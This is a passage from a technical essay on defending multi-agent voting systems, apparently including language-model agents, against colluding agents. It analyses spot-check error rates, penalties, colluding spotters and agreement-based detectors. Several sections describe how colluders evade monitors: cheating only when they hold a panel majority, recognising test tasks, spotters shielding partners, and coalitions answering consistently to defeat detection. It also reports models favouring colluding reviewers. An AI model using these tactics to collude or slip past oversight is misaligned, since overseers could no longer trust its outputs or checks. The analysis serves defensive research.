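Poor checks slow clearance. With a miss rate of 50%, two straight failures still exclude an agent, but clearance takes eight straight passes. With a miss rate of 80%, exclusion takes four straight failures and clearance takes 27 straight passes. The limits also depend on the designer's estimates of α and β, so a designer who underestimates the miss rate will clear agents too soon.

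If the system relied on the ordinary first checks for these tests, it would take about 45 rounds to reach a verdict on a colluder in the starting pool, compared with 19 under the published rule. It is therefore better to run the tests one after another in the same round. Oikarinen and Xing's model has a fee for each spotter, not for each test, so this would add almost nothing to the cost if a spotter can set several short tests for one fee.

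In a pool of ten honest agents, 60 single tests over 60 rounds would wrongly exclude three. If the system used the same 60 tests for Wald's method and restarted it after each clearance, it would reach about 17 verdicts and wrongly exclude 0.06 agents on average.

### Confirming before a group exclusion

The simplest remedy for wrongful group exclusions is to require a second spotter to confirm the failure. This cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one wrongful group exclusion in 60 rounds with honest majorities from 95% to 14%. But a colluding majority now escapes if either spotter misses it, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 36%.

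In the opening round, if the system also accepts the output whenever confirmation fails, the share of rounds with an accepted wrong output rises from 1.7% to 3.1%, while the share with an accepted correct output rises from 68.9% to 72.3%.

The system can reject an output after one failed check but exclude the winners only after two. The rate of wrong outputs then stays at 1.7%, and the higher miss rate applies only to exclusion. Exclusion should require stronger evidence because a wrongly rejected output only means repeating one task.

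Confirmation is one of several responses to a failed second check. The table compares the average effects of these responses when the check has wrongly flagged a majority of four honest agents and when it has correctly flagged a majority of three colluders.

| Response | Honest agents lost, of 4 | Colluders removed, of 3 | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all the winners | 4 | 3 | none |
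| Exclude all if a second winner also fails | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Exclude only the agent that failed | 1 | 1 | none |
| Test the other winners and exclude each that fails | 1.15 | 2.6 | 2 or 3 |

Confirmation takes one extra test, and it saves nearly all the honest agents while still removing four-fifths of the colluders. Using a different winner for that test also protects the group from a member that fails every test because of a fault.

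Individual testing removes slightly more colluders, but it needs more tests and removes more honest agents. It may still be better for a mixed majority, in which honest agents have accidentally given the same wrong answer as colluders, because confirmation would expel those honest agents too.

In a pool of ten honest agents with one spotter and a panel of four, requiring confirmation for group exclusions cuts average losses from 0.25 agents per round to 0.06. The first check accounts for 0.05 of the remaining losses. Confirming its flags too would cut the total to about 0.01, or less than one agent in 60 rounds.

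### Retesting, suspension and lost points

The next table compares immediate exclusion with two milder responses. It covers one honest agent and one colluder over 60 rounds, counting only the first check and assuming the pool stays in its starting state with one spotter.

| Response to a failed first check | Honest agent permanently excluded | Colluder permanently excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude at once | 18% | 96% |
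| Exclude after a second failure in a later round | 1.7% | 84% |
| Retest at once and exclude if it fails again | 1.0% | 93% |

An immediate retest is better than waiting for a second failure. It protects honest agents because they must fail twice in a row, and it catches colluders sooner because they do not have to be selected again.

Suspension lets both honest agents and colluders return without a further test. If a failed first check suspended an agent for 20 rounds, an honest agent would be available 94% of the time and a colluder 48%. Suspending agents for 60 rounds would lower these figures to 83% and 24%. Because colluders keep returning, suspension works better if agents also have to pass new tests before they can vote. SETI@home used a similar rule for restoring trusted status.

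A less obvious drawback of deducting points for a failed check is that a colluder stays much longer than it would under immediate exclusion. Suppose it starts with 5 points and loses 2 for each failed check, so that it leaves at the third failure. As its points fall, the master agent selects it, and therefore checks it, less often. Removing it takes about 144 rounds, compared with 19 for immediate exclusion, and the master agent selects it about 15 times before it leaves instead of five. Points won in successful votes would delay its removal further.

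A designer could avoid this by selecting agents for tests separately from selecting them for work. An agent with a low score would then seldom vote but would often be tested. The published design cannot do this because its first check covers only the agents chosen for the round.

### When penalties change behaviour

So far, the purpose of a penalty has been to remove colluders. A penalty may also deter agents from colluding, if they compare what they would gain with what they might lose.

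Let g be an agent's gain from colluding, q the probability that it faces a check, and F the cost to the agent of being flagged. If it colludes, its expected payoff is g − qF(1 − β). If it is honest, it can still suffer a false alarm, so its expected payoff is −qFα. Honesty pays if

g < qF(1 − α − β).

With q = 10% and F = 100, perfect checks deter an agent whose gain from colluding is below 10. At the example error rates, that limit falls to 7.5. Misses reduce the expected penalty for colluding, and false alarms increase the expected penalty for honest agents, so a one-percentage-point rise in either error rate weakens deterrence by the same amount.

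The designer can restore the limit by checking more often or by raising the penalty, but both increase the average loss to honest agents from false alarms. If q and F are just high enough to deter an agent with gain g, each honest agent loses gα / (1 − α − β) on average. This is 6.7% of g at the example rates and 33% if the miss rate is 80%. Neither q nor F appears in this expression, so only more accurate checks can reduce the loss.

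Deterrence is a better argument for the group penalty than the simulation results are. A second check on one of three winners gives each a one-in-three chance of being tested. Penalising all three together exposes each winner to the same risk as testing it directly, so q rises from one-third to 1 without any more checks. Confirmation lowers the deterred gain only from 0.75F to 0.64F, and it cuts an honest winner's expected loss from 0.05F to 0.0025F.

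False alarms also reduce F. Permanent exclusion takes away an agent's future work, which is worth less if the agent expects to be wrongly excluded anyway. In the published design with one spotter and a panel of four, an honest agent that always votes with the majority has about a 6% chance of wrongful exclusion each time it takes part, so it can expect about 16 rounds of work, however long the system runs. Near the end of a fixed-length run, F falls towards zero even with perfect checks, because little future work remains.

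### What the economics of legal error adds

Economists derived the same condition for courts. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) credits Ivan Png's 1986 paper on judicial error with the point that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both reduce deterrence. In its version of the condition, q is the probability of detection and F is a fine. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) groups Png's work with other models that treat obeying the law as a yes-or-no choice, including *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989).

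This literature also explains the appeal of rare checks with severe penalties. In an example by Polinsky and Shavell, a fine of $4,000 with a 25% chance of detection deters as well as a fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance, because the expected fine is $1,000 either way, but the larger fine is cheaper to enforce. They find that when people care only about average outcomes, the highest possible fine remains the best choice even if courts make mistakes.

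The conclusion changes if people dislike risk. The possibility of a large mistaken fine then harms innocent people, and since they usually far outnumber the guilty, the best fine may be much lower. Mistaken fines also discourage people from taking part in useful activities. This is also a concern in volunteer computing, because honest volunteers can leave.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that for people who dislike risk, false convictions weaken deterrence more than false acquittals do. In two laboratory experiments, they let participants choose whether to steal from others under different probabilities of each error. Both errors had a large effect on theft, and false convictions had the larger one. Differences in the expected benefit of stealing fully explained the gap, with no sign of a separate aversion to unjust punishment. (Readers who consult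 these works should note that "Type I error" means a false conviction in this paper but a false acquittal in Polinsky and Shavell's.)

Some economists dispute the claim that false convictions weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca report Isaac Ehrlich's argument that onlookers may mistake a false conviction for a correct one and conclude that crime seldom goes unpunished. They also cite Henrik Lando, who argues that convicting the wrong person for a real crime does not weaken deterrence. This is probably because people run that risk whether or not they commit a crime themselves, so the risk does not affect their decision to commit one.

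Lando's argument applies only weakly to spot checks. A spotter tests a particular agent and decides whether that agent colludes, rather than starting from a known offence and looking for the culprit. An agent that colludes therefore faces the risk of being caught in place of the risk of a false alarm, as the formula assumes. Ehrlich's argument could apply if agents see exclusions but cannot tell which were mistaken, though it relies on keeping them misinformed.

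Treating honesty as a yes-or-no choice ignores the possibility that honest agents become too cautious. Schwartz describes models in which a driver chooses how fast to go and a court may set the legal limit too low. The driver may then go more slowly than is sensible to reduce the chance of a mistaken judgment. Similarly, an honest agent could repeat every calculation or give the answer it expects the majority to give. Repeating calculations wastes resources, but copying the expected majority is worse because voting depends on agents reaching their answers independently.

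A more basic objection is that many agents do not respond to penalties. The colluders in Oikarinen and Xing's simulations always return the same wrong vote, whatever the penalty. A computer with a hidden fault cannot choose to stop making errors, and a saboteur may value doing damage more than staying in the pool. A language model can respond to a penalty only if it has information about the penalty or its training has made it respond to one. If the credibility score is kept only in the master agent's records, the model gets neither the information nor the training.

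For such agents, the deterrence condition is irrelevant and a penalty is useful only for removing them. Making the penalty harsher then increases the harm from false alarms without preventing any collusion. Designers who do not know which kind of agent they face have good reason to choose confirmation and retesting, which help with both kinds.

### Games in which rare checks are enough

*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013) applies game theory to workers that do respond to penalties. A master gives the same task to several workers, which may belong to secret groups. Each group either computes the task once and shares the answer, or makes one up to save effort. The paper assumes the worst case, in which all cheating groups return the same wrong answer.

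The master announces in advance the probability p that it will verify the answers. If it verifies, it pays the honest workers and fines the cheaters. If it does not, it accepts the majority answer and follows one of three payment rules: pay everyone, pay only the majority, or pay no one.

Let c be the cost of computing the task, B the payment to a worker, P the fine for cheating, and w the number of workers in a group. If the master pays everyone or no one when it does not verify, honesty is the best choice for the group when

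p > c / [w(B + P)].

With c = 1, B = 2 and P = 8, the master must verify more than 10% of the time to deter a lone worker from cheating, but only 3.3% of the time to deter a group of three. Larger groups are easier to deter because their members already share the cost of one computation, so each saves less by cheating. The master does not know the group sizes, so it has to plan for the smallest.

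Paying only the majority raises the required rate to 25% for the lone worker. A worker that expects the others to cheat would lose its payment by disagreeing with them, so it needs a stronger reason to be honest. Oikarinen and Xing's scoring creates similar pressure by taking points from agents that vote with the minority.

Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that computing costs volunteers nothing (c = 0). The required verification rate is then zero, so any positive chance of verification is enough under two of the three payment rules. They prove that the master can then give the task to a single worker, verify it arbitrarily rarely and still be certain of getting the correct answer. For paid workers, a single worker is also the best choice if the master can choose only the number of workers, but the verification rate may have to be high.

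They also report an earlier study by Yurkewych, Levine and Rosenberg (2005), in which a master audits paid workers at a rate it chooses. That study likewise found that giving each task to one worker was cost-effective, especially when workers might collude.

These results require the master to keep its promise to verify. If every worker is honest, a master that pays for verification would rather skip it, and workers who expect this no longer have a reason to be honest. Fernández Anta and colleagues found that when the master can reconsider, an outcome with only honest workers is possible only if verification costs nothing. They propose fixing the verification rate beforehand, which a program can do more credibly than a person.

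They also assume that verification always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and that honest workers never make errors. Each task has one correct answer, and workers care only about their own payoffs. The game lasts one round, so workers have no reputation to lose and the pool cannot run out.

### The same games with a fallible verifier

Suppose that the verifier rejects a right answer with probability α and accepts a wrong one with probability β. A rejected worker loses its payment and pays the fine, even if it was honest. Repeating the comparison between honesty and cheating gives

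p > c / [w(B + P)(1 − α − β)].

The required verification rate is the original rate divided by Youden's index. At the example rates, the verification rate for a lone worker must be above 13.3% instead of 10%. If the index is below c / [w(B + P)], which is 0.1 in this case, even verifying every answer is not enough.

False alarms create a further problem if the master pays only for answers it has verified. An honest worker will take part only if its average earnings exceed its computing cost, which requires p[(1 − α)B − αP] > c. The next table gives the rate needed for both honesty and participation under each payment rule, for a lone worker with the same costs as before.

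| Verifier | Pays everyone if not verifying | Pays only the majority | Pays no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| α = 5%, β = 20% | 13% | 32% | 67% |
| α = 5%, β = 80% | 67% | 86% | 67% |
| α = 20%, β = 20% | 17% | 38% | impossible |

In the last row, mistaken fines cancel out an honest worker's earnings, so it would not take part at any verification rate. Raising the fine would make this worse. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, increasing the fine from 8 to 20 would drive away honest workers that are paid only for verified answers.

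The result for volunteers is less sensitive to errors. With c = 0, any positive verification rate still favours honesty, as long as Youden's index is above zero. But this assumes that workers cheat to save effort, as they do in these games, whereas colluders in a vote may benefit from the wrong answer itself.

Suppose a lone worker gains 5 whenever the master accepts its wrong answer, and the master pays for every answer it does not verify. The required verification rate then rises from 10% to 40% with a perfect verifier, and to 52% at the example error rates. For a volunteer with no computing cost but the same payment and fine, the rates would be 33% and 43%, so rare verification would no longer be enough.

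## Spotters that share blind spots or belong to the coalition

Confirming a failed check with a second spotter helps only if the second does not repeat the first one's mistake. Spotters that use the same test tasks or run the same model may share a blind spot, and a spotter that belongs to the coalition may give wrong verdicts on purpose. Unless a source is named, the figures below are new calculations using the usual example rates of α = 5% and β = 20%.

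### Why repeating a check may not help

Suppose 10% of colluders are invisible to every spotter, perhaps because they recognise the test tasks that all the spotters use. If a single check misses 20% of all colluders, it misses one in nine of the other colluders, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The table shows what happens when an agent faces several checks and any one of them can flag it. It assumes that false alarms are independent.

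| Checks | Colluders missed, independent errors | Colluders missed, 10% invisible | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 22.6% |

Independent misses and shared blind spots look the same after one check. After three checks, spotters with shared blind spots miss 10.1% of colluders, compared with 0.8% if their misses were independent. Further checks would catch almost no more colluders but would raise more false alarms. Wald's sequential test would also clear every colluder who is invisible to all the spotters.

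Shared false alarms also weaken confirmation. If 2% of honest agents look like colluders to every spotter and α is still 5% overall, requiring a second failure lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.1%, rather than the 0.25% expected if false alarms were independent.

Repeating a check removes only errors caused by something that changes between checks. Using a new task guards against a wrong reference answer, and testing a different winner guards against one faulty computer. Neither change helps if every spotter compares answers too strictly, so the designer then needs a spotter that works differently. In the example, adding a second spotter whose misses are independent of the first's would cut the miss rate to 4%, which no number of identical spotters could do.

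### When a spotter is a colluder

In Oikarinen and Xing's 2025 design, spotters come from the same pool as the other agents, so some may be colluders. Language models may also prefer colluding spotters. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) found that models in a code-review simulation sometimes favoured colluding reviewers.

Suppose a third of the spotters are colluders that pass every colluder and flag every honest agent. The average rates become

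α = 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 = 0.37 and β = 2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 = 0.47,

and Youden's index falls from 0.75 to 0.17. A more cautious colluding spotter might protect its partners but judge honest agents fairly. The next table compares the two strategies in the opening round, with 5 colluders in a pool of 15, one spotter per check and a panel of four. For simplicity, choosing the spotters does not change the make-up of the pool.

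| Spotters | Youden's index | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.75 | 68.9% | 1.7% |
| A third pass every colluder | 0.48 | 64.7% | 4.0% |
| A third also flag every honest agent | 0.17 | 43.2% | 6.4% |
| No checks | – | 59.3% | 7.7% |

In the third row, the defence is worse than having no checks. It returns far fewer correct outputs, and 12.9% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, compared with 11.5% for four unchecked voters. Its opening round also expels an average of 0.95 honest agents and 0.35 colluders, whereas with honest spotters it would expel 0.14 honest agents and 0.43 colluders.

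These figures apply when the master agent chooses a new spotter for the second check. If the same spotter does both checks, a colluding spotter can remove an honest voter and then approve the coalition's win. The rate of accepted wrong outputs then rises from 6.4% to 9.2%.

Taking the majority verdict of three spotters helps much less here than when spotters make only honest mistakes, raising the index only from 0.17 to 0.25. More generally, if a fraction c of spotters always lie and the rest have an index of J, the combined index is (1 − c)J − c. This reaches zero when c is J / (1 + J), or 43% at the example rates. With a larger share of liars, a flag becomes evidence that an agent is honest. Even if the honest spotters are perfect, the index reaches zero when half of all spotters lie.

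### What mutual reports can reveal

The same limit of one-half appears in the theory of unreliable testers. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien modelled a digital system whose components test each other. A working component reports correctly on those it tests, while a faulty one may report anything. The problem is to find the faulty components from the reports alone.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) explains why honest agents must be a majority. Suppose six agents split into two groups of three, and each group calls its own members honest and the others corrupt. The reports would be the same whichever group was corrupt, so no analysis of them can identify the corrupt group.

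Even with an honest majority, finding every corrupt agent takes many tests. If there may be t corrupt agents, each agent needs at least t testers. With fewer, all of an agent's testers might be corrupt, and their reports couldn't establish whether it is corrupt too. The 2026 paper's standard pool of 150 agents, 50 of them colluders, would need at least 7,500 tests.

Alon and colleagues show that the number is much smaller if the system can leave a few agents unclassified. Each agent then needs only a fixed number of testers, however large the pool is, as long as the network of tests is hard to split. The method links two agents if each reports that the other is honest. An honest agent never vouches for a corrupt one, so every cluster of linked agents is entirely honest or entirely corrupt. Because the network is hard to split, nearly all the honest agents are in one cluster. If that cluster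 contains more than half the pool, it must be honest, and the system can use its members' reports to classify almost everyone else.

This is quick when honest agents have a clear majority. When they outnumber corrupt agents by only one, the reports still contain the answer, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. If removing a few agents would break the network of tests into small pieces, corrupt agents in those positions can prevent the system from identifying even one honest agent with certainty, even when 99% of the pool is honest.

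The proof requires that honest testers never err, and misses would be especially harmful. Suppose all 15 agents in the standard pool test one another, and the colluders vouch for everyone. There are 50 pairs of one honest agent and one colluder, and a single miss in any of them joins the two clusters. This happens 39% of the time at a miss rate of 1%, and is practically certain at 20%. False alarms do little damage here because they remove only about 10% of the links between honest agents, and the rest hold the cluster together.

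*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) traces research on reports with errors back to the 1970s and questions the assumption that colluders always protect each other. In its model, corrupt agents do better if they sometimes report one another as corrupt, because this makes it harder to identify anyone as honest.

### Having agents repeat each other's work

Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, adapts mutual testing to volunteer computing. After a participant submits an answer to its task, the supervisor tests it by giving the same task to another participant and comparing the results. Results from two honest participants match, results from an honest participant and a cheater differ, and results from two cheaters can match if they collude.

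The algorithm finds every false answer in three rounds of testing if at most 5% of participants cheat (for example, up to 16 out of 320).

1. The supervisor divides the participants into 80 groups of four, and each member tests the next in a circle. It sets aside every group with a mismatch. There can be at most 16 of these, or 64 participants. In each remaining group, the members are either all honest or all cheaters.
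2. Suppose 64 groups remain, of which at most four consist of cheaters. Each group tests four others in a pattern that connects at least 28 honest groups through matching results. A connected set that large cannot consist of cheaters, so the supervisor now has 112 participants it can trust.
3. Of these trusted participants, 64 test those set aside in the first round, and 36 test one member of each unresolved group.

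Each task needs six copies. A version for up to 10% cheaters takes five rounds and 12 copies. Goodrich considers this practical only when missing even one cheater would be too harmful. It would not cover the standard pools in Oikarinen and Xing's papers, where a third of the agents collude.

The algorithm also excludes what Goodrich calls traitors, participants that do their own tasks correctly but confirm cheaters' false answers, as a cautious colluding spotter does. With k traitors, any method that is always right needs a number of rounds at least proportional to k.

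Honest participants must not make mistakes either. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 19% of the all-honest groups would show a mismatch in the first round. In the example, the supervisor would set aside about 112 participants instead of 64, far more than the algorithm allows for.

Goodrich also offers a scheme that requires less work and tolerates traitors but does not catch every cheater. The supervisor sends a second copy of a task only after the first result has arrived, so a cheater must commit to its result before it knows whether a partner will receive the copy. If 95% of participants are outside the coalition, copying 52.6% of tasks catches half of all cheating attempts. A participant that cheats ten times then has a 99.9% chance of being caught at least once. The chance of catching a single attempt cannot exceed the share of participants outside the coalition, which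 is 67% in the standard pool.

### Looking for patterns of agreement

A defence can also look for colluders in the record of past votes, which requires neither a trusted spotter nor tasks with known answers. Staab and Engel (2009), in *Collusion Detection for Grid Computing*, count how often each pair of workers is on the same side of a vote, whether in the majority or the minority. A clustering program then groups workers with similar records, and the method treats everyone outside the largest cluster as a suspect.

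Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009), in *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, first count the votes against each worker to find those that often make mistakes on their own. If a worker with a better record has lost a vote, they ask up to two reliable workers to repeat the task. If the result changes, the original winners become suspects.

*A Dynamic Approach for Characterizing Collusion in Desktop Grids* (Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, 2010) describes a method that updates groups of workers as each result arrives. Each worker starts in its own group. One version merges groups that have agreed often enough without any disagreement, and separates workers that later disagree. Another version estimates collusion directly but needs a separate way to decide which answer is correct.

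To decide whether to raise an alarm, *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) sends an old task to workers that have not seen it before and looks for two sets of workers, each agreeing on a different answer. If it finds them, it collects more votes, divides the workers into two groups and tries to work out which is honest.

| Method | Signal | Assumption about honest agents | Errors in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
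| Staab and Engel | Pairs often on the same side of a vote | Over half the pool, and their mistakes differ | Almost none with enough votes, but many votes may be necessary |
| Silaghi and colleagues | Votes against workers with good records | Over half the pool | At least ten times fewer wrong outputs than plain voting |
| Canon and colleagues | Groups that agree internally and disagree with the largest group | At least half the pool, and their mistakes differ | Groups usually correct, but collusion rates often too low |
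| Esmaeili and Mtibaa | Two sets of matching answers to one task | At least two agents, which rarely err | About 98% accuracy in detecting collusion, and over 80% in identifying colluders |

### Colluders that cheat only when they can win

These methods work best against colluders that always cheat. Staab and Engel simulated 100 workers, ten of them colluders, with three workers voting on each task. When the colluders always cheated, the better of two clustering programs could identify all of them, with no false alarms, after about four shared votes per pair. When they cheated only on tasks where they held a majority of the votes, it needed about 60, and the other program missed them even after 200.

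The cautious colluders are hard to find because they usually behave honestly. A cautious colluder disagrees with an honest worker on the same panel only if the third member is also a colluder, which happens about 9% of the time. Varying the number of voters unpredictably would make this strategy riskier, because colluders could no longer be sure they had a majority.

Collecting 60 shared votes per pair in a pool of 100 would take about 99,000 tasks, because a panel of three covers only three of the 4,950 pairs. In the standard 2025 experiment, 60 rounds with four voters each would give an average of only 3.4 shared votes per pair, even if no one left the pool. The method therefore suits large systems with long records better than a small defence that must act within a few rounds.

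Silaghi and colleagues needed about 30 votes per worker, but their method never finds colluders that cheat only when they fill the whole panel, because nobody votes against them. The researchers expect this to cause about one wrong output in 1,000. However, if 40% of workers are colluders, they fill 6.4% of three-member panels, so the estimate holds only if they pass up most of their chances to cheat.

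The method of Canon and colleagues was also inaccurate when workers cheated only occasionally. In one run, 20 of 100 workers colluded half the time. Both versions of the method separated colluders from honest workers, but the version that estimates collusion directly put the collusion rate at 28%. If a colluder has no partner on its panel, no other worker matches its wrong answer, and the method counts that answer as an ordinary fault. When only 2% of workers colluded, again half the time, neither version reached a reliable estimate. With a collusion rate of 1%, the method detected no collusion, and the measured error was small only because an estimate of zero is close to 1%.

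### Can a method cope with a colluding majority?

Esmaeili and Mtibaa report that SERENE works even when 90% of workers collude. This seems to contradict the theory of mutual testing, but they assume in their simulations that colluders cheat only when they have a majority on the panel, and even then only with a fixed probability.

SERENE uses the occasions when colluders answer honestly. If workers from both groups have given the same answer to a task, it treats that answer as correct and gives the task to other workers. Those that answer wrongly are probably colluders.

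A coalition that shares a record of its answers could pass every test of this kind by never changing its answer to a task. SERENE tests the larger group first and declares it honest if every member passes, so under the published rules it would clear a colluding majority and blame the honest workers. The theory shows that no method can work against every strategy, and SERENE works only against the less careful ones.

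Esmaeili and Mtibaa found Staab and Engel's method much less accurate than their own, but they gave it only eight or 12 shared votes per pair of workers. Their colluders were the cautious kind, for which the method needed about 60 shared votes per pair in the original paper when colluders were 10% of the pool. A more persuasive criticism is that the older method often split workers into two groups when there was no collusion, which produces false alarms because the method flags everyone outside the largest group.

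### Honest agents with the same fault

Two honest workers with the same software bug may return identical wrong answers. They resemble colluders under Staab and Engel's method because they repeatedly side with each other against the rest. They can also set off SERENE's alarm, which requires only two matching answers that differ from the majority's. When Silaghi and colleagues simulated many faulty workers and few colluders, their method labelled some faulty workers as colluders because they happened to vote together.

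Canon and colleagues avoid the problem by defining collusion to include shared bugs and viruses. Their follow-up, *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, uses the term for any correlated errors, "either malicious or inadvertent". Its algorithm estimates the chance that an answer is correct from the groups that support it, and requests more results if that chance is too low.

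This broad definition makes sense when a system decides whether to accept an answer, because a shared bug can make a wrong answer win a vote, just as a conspiracy can. It makes less sense for penalties, because Oikarinen and Xing's defence would permanently exclude honest workers whose bug a software update could fix.

Votes can sometimes help distinguish collusion from faults. A faulty worker's errors don't depend on who else is on the panel, but a cautious colluder cheats only when it has enough partners there. If a worker's error rate rises sharply when particular workers join it, collusion is the more likely cause. This test can't distinguish colluders that always cheat from faulty workers, so a designer would also have to check whether the suspects share a software version or type of processor.

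### Comparing the verdicts of spotters

The same idea can expose colluding spotters. Suppose two spotters independently test the same agents, a third of which are colluders. At the example rates, two honest spotters agree on 83% of verdicts, while an honest spotter and one that always lies agree on only 10%. If most spotters are honest, a few shared tests are enough to reveal the liar.

A spotter that lies only to protect colluders is harder to find. It agrees with an honest spotter 67% of the time, and distinguishing this reliably from 83% would take about a hundred shared tests. In the 2025 design, each spotter tests a different agent, so the master agent has no overlapping verdicts to compare. Some overlap would reduce coverage but would let the master agent check its spotters.

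Comparing the spotters' verdicts cannot reveal a blind spot that they all share. Spotters that miss the same colluders agree more often than spotters that make independent mistakes, so they look more reliable. To find a shared blind spot, a designer has to plant agents that collude on purpose and count how many of them the spotters miss.

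## Measuring how often spotters err

A designer can also use planted agents to estimate α and β, which the calculations so far have assumed. The designer runs the spotter on agents built to be honest and counts the flags, then runs it on agents built to collude and counts the passes. If the spotter flags 15 of 300 honest agents and passes 20 of 100 colluders, the estimates are α = 5% and β = 20%, the usual example rates. The figures below are new calculations unless a source is named.

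### How many trials it takes

An estimate of α from n trials has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 · √(α(1 − α) / n), and the same formula works for β. In the example, the margin is 2.5 percentage points for α and 7.8 points for β. Narrowing the margin for α to one point would take about 1,800 checks of honest agents.

The formula is unreliable for a very good spotter. If 300 checks produce no false alarms, it gives an estimate of zero with a margin of zero, although the spotter may have been lucky. Statisticians usually handle this by solving (1 − α)^n = 0.05 to find the highest α that would still give a clean record 5% of the time. The solution is close to 3 / n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, α could still be as high as 1%.

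A false-alarm rate (α) of 1% is too high for the two-stage defence, because it gives a 45% chance of wrongly expelling a whole winning group within 60 rounds. Showing that α is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no false alarms, and more if any occur.

| False alarms in the trial | Checks needed to show α is below 1% | Checks needed to show α is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
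| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A spotter is likely to pass such a trial only if its true α is well below the target. If its true α is 0.05%, half the target, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 checks without a false alarm. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

These numbers also depend on errors being independent from one check to the next. If some honest agents fail every test because of a fault, checking the same ten agents 300 times each tells the designer little about an eleventh. From ten clean records, the designer can conclude only that fewer than 26% of honest agents have such a fault, so the checks need to cover 3,000 different agents.

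Estimating β is harder because planted colluders use only strategies the designer has thought of. The spotter will look good if they answer every test wrongly and poor if they recognise tests. The second check needs its own trial, with colluders that have just won a vote.

Investigating the spotter's real verdicts can also provide evidence, but checking only flagged agents cannot give β, because the missed colluders are all among the agents that passed. If 10% of agents collude, the example rates leave only one colluder in every 44 agents that pass.

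### Setting a threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* sets the threshold with a standard method that needs only honest cases. The method sorts the scores of m honest cases from lowest to highest and takes the score at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the target false-alarm rate. With 999 honest cases and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score.

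For a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the 999th score, the highest in the list. With fewer than 999 honest cases, the required position would be past the end of the list, so no observed score could serve as the threshold.

This method meets the target on average over many calibrations, but any single calibration may miss it. If the threshold is the highest of 999 honest scores, the chance that the true α exceeds 0.1% is 0.999^999, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 honest cases, by the rule of three.

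### Correcting a count of colluders

A designer who knows α and β can estimate how many colluders a pool contains from the share of agents that spotters flag. That share includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If a fraction π of the agents are colluders, the flagged share is

p = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α.

Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

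π = (p − α) / (1 − α − β).

If spotters flag 12% of agents at the example rates, the estimated share of colluders, π, is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In a pool of 150 agents, that is 18 flags and about 14 colluders. About 11 of the flagged agents are colluders and about seven are honest, while about three colluders pass unflagged. The formula estimates the number of colluders without identifying them.

The estimate is also rough. Even if α and β are exactly right, chance variation in the verdicts gives a 95% range of about 6 to 22 colluders. Errors in α matter most when colluders are rare. In this example, an error of one percentage point in α shifts the estimate by about 1.2 percentage points, while the same error in β shifts it by only 0.12. If α were really 8%, the estimate from the same 18 flags would be about eight colluders instead of 14. If the flagged share is below α, the estimate is negative,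 which usually means that there are few or no colluders or the designer has overestimated α.

A master agent could use this estimate to decide when to switch from testing more agents to confirming flags. It would need to test a random sample of the pool, because the first check in Oikarinen and Xing's defence favours the agents with the most points.

### Estimating errors without known cases

Sometimes nobody knows for certain which agents are honest. Comparing several spotters can still reveal their error rates, if their errors are independent.

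Suppose two spotters test the same agents. The designer observes three independent figures: the share of agents that both flag, the share that only the first flags, and the share that only the second flags. These are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are each spotter's α and β and the proportion of colluders. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second group of agents solves the problem if it has a different proportion of colluders and the spotters' error rates stay the same. The second group adds three observed figures and only one unknown, making six of each. Adding a third spotter to the original group also works, and gives seven of each.

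The method works because spotters who err independently seldom flag the same innocent agent, so nearly all the agents that two spotters both flag are colluders. The designer can then measure how often each spotter misses agents that the others catch.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a more general procedure in 1979 that works for any larger number of checkers. For spotters, it can start by treating the majority verdict on each agent as correct and using it to estimate each spotter's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each agent is a colluder from those rates, giving more weight to the more accurate spotters. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

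Swapping "honest" and "colluder" throughout would fit the spotters' verdicts equally well. To choose between the two solutions, the designer has to assume that spotters are right more often than chance. That assumption may be false if many of them belong to the coalition.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose a third of the pool colludes and three spotters each miss 20% of colluders, but half of those misses are colluders that no spotter can detect. These colluders have records like those of honest agents, so the calculation counts them as honest. It gives a β of about 11% instead of 20%, and estimates that 30% of the pool colludes instead of 33%. Testing more agents would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. If the spotters all flag the same honest agents, the calculation also counts those agents as colluders.

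### Error rates of current detectors

Most available measurements on language-model agents come from detectors that examine messages or activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Neither kind of detector gives agents a test with a known answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations.

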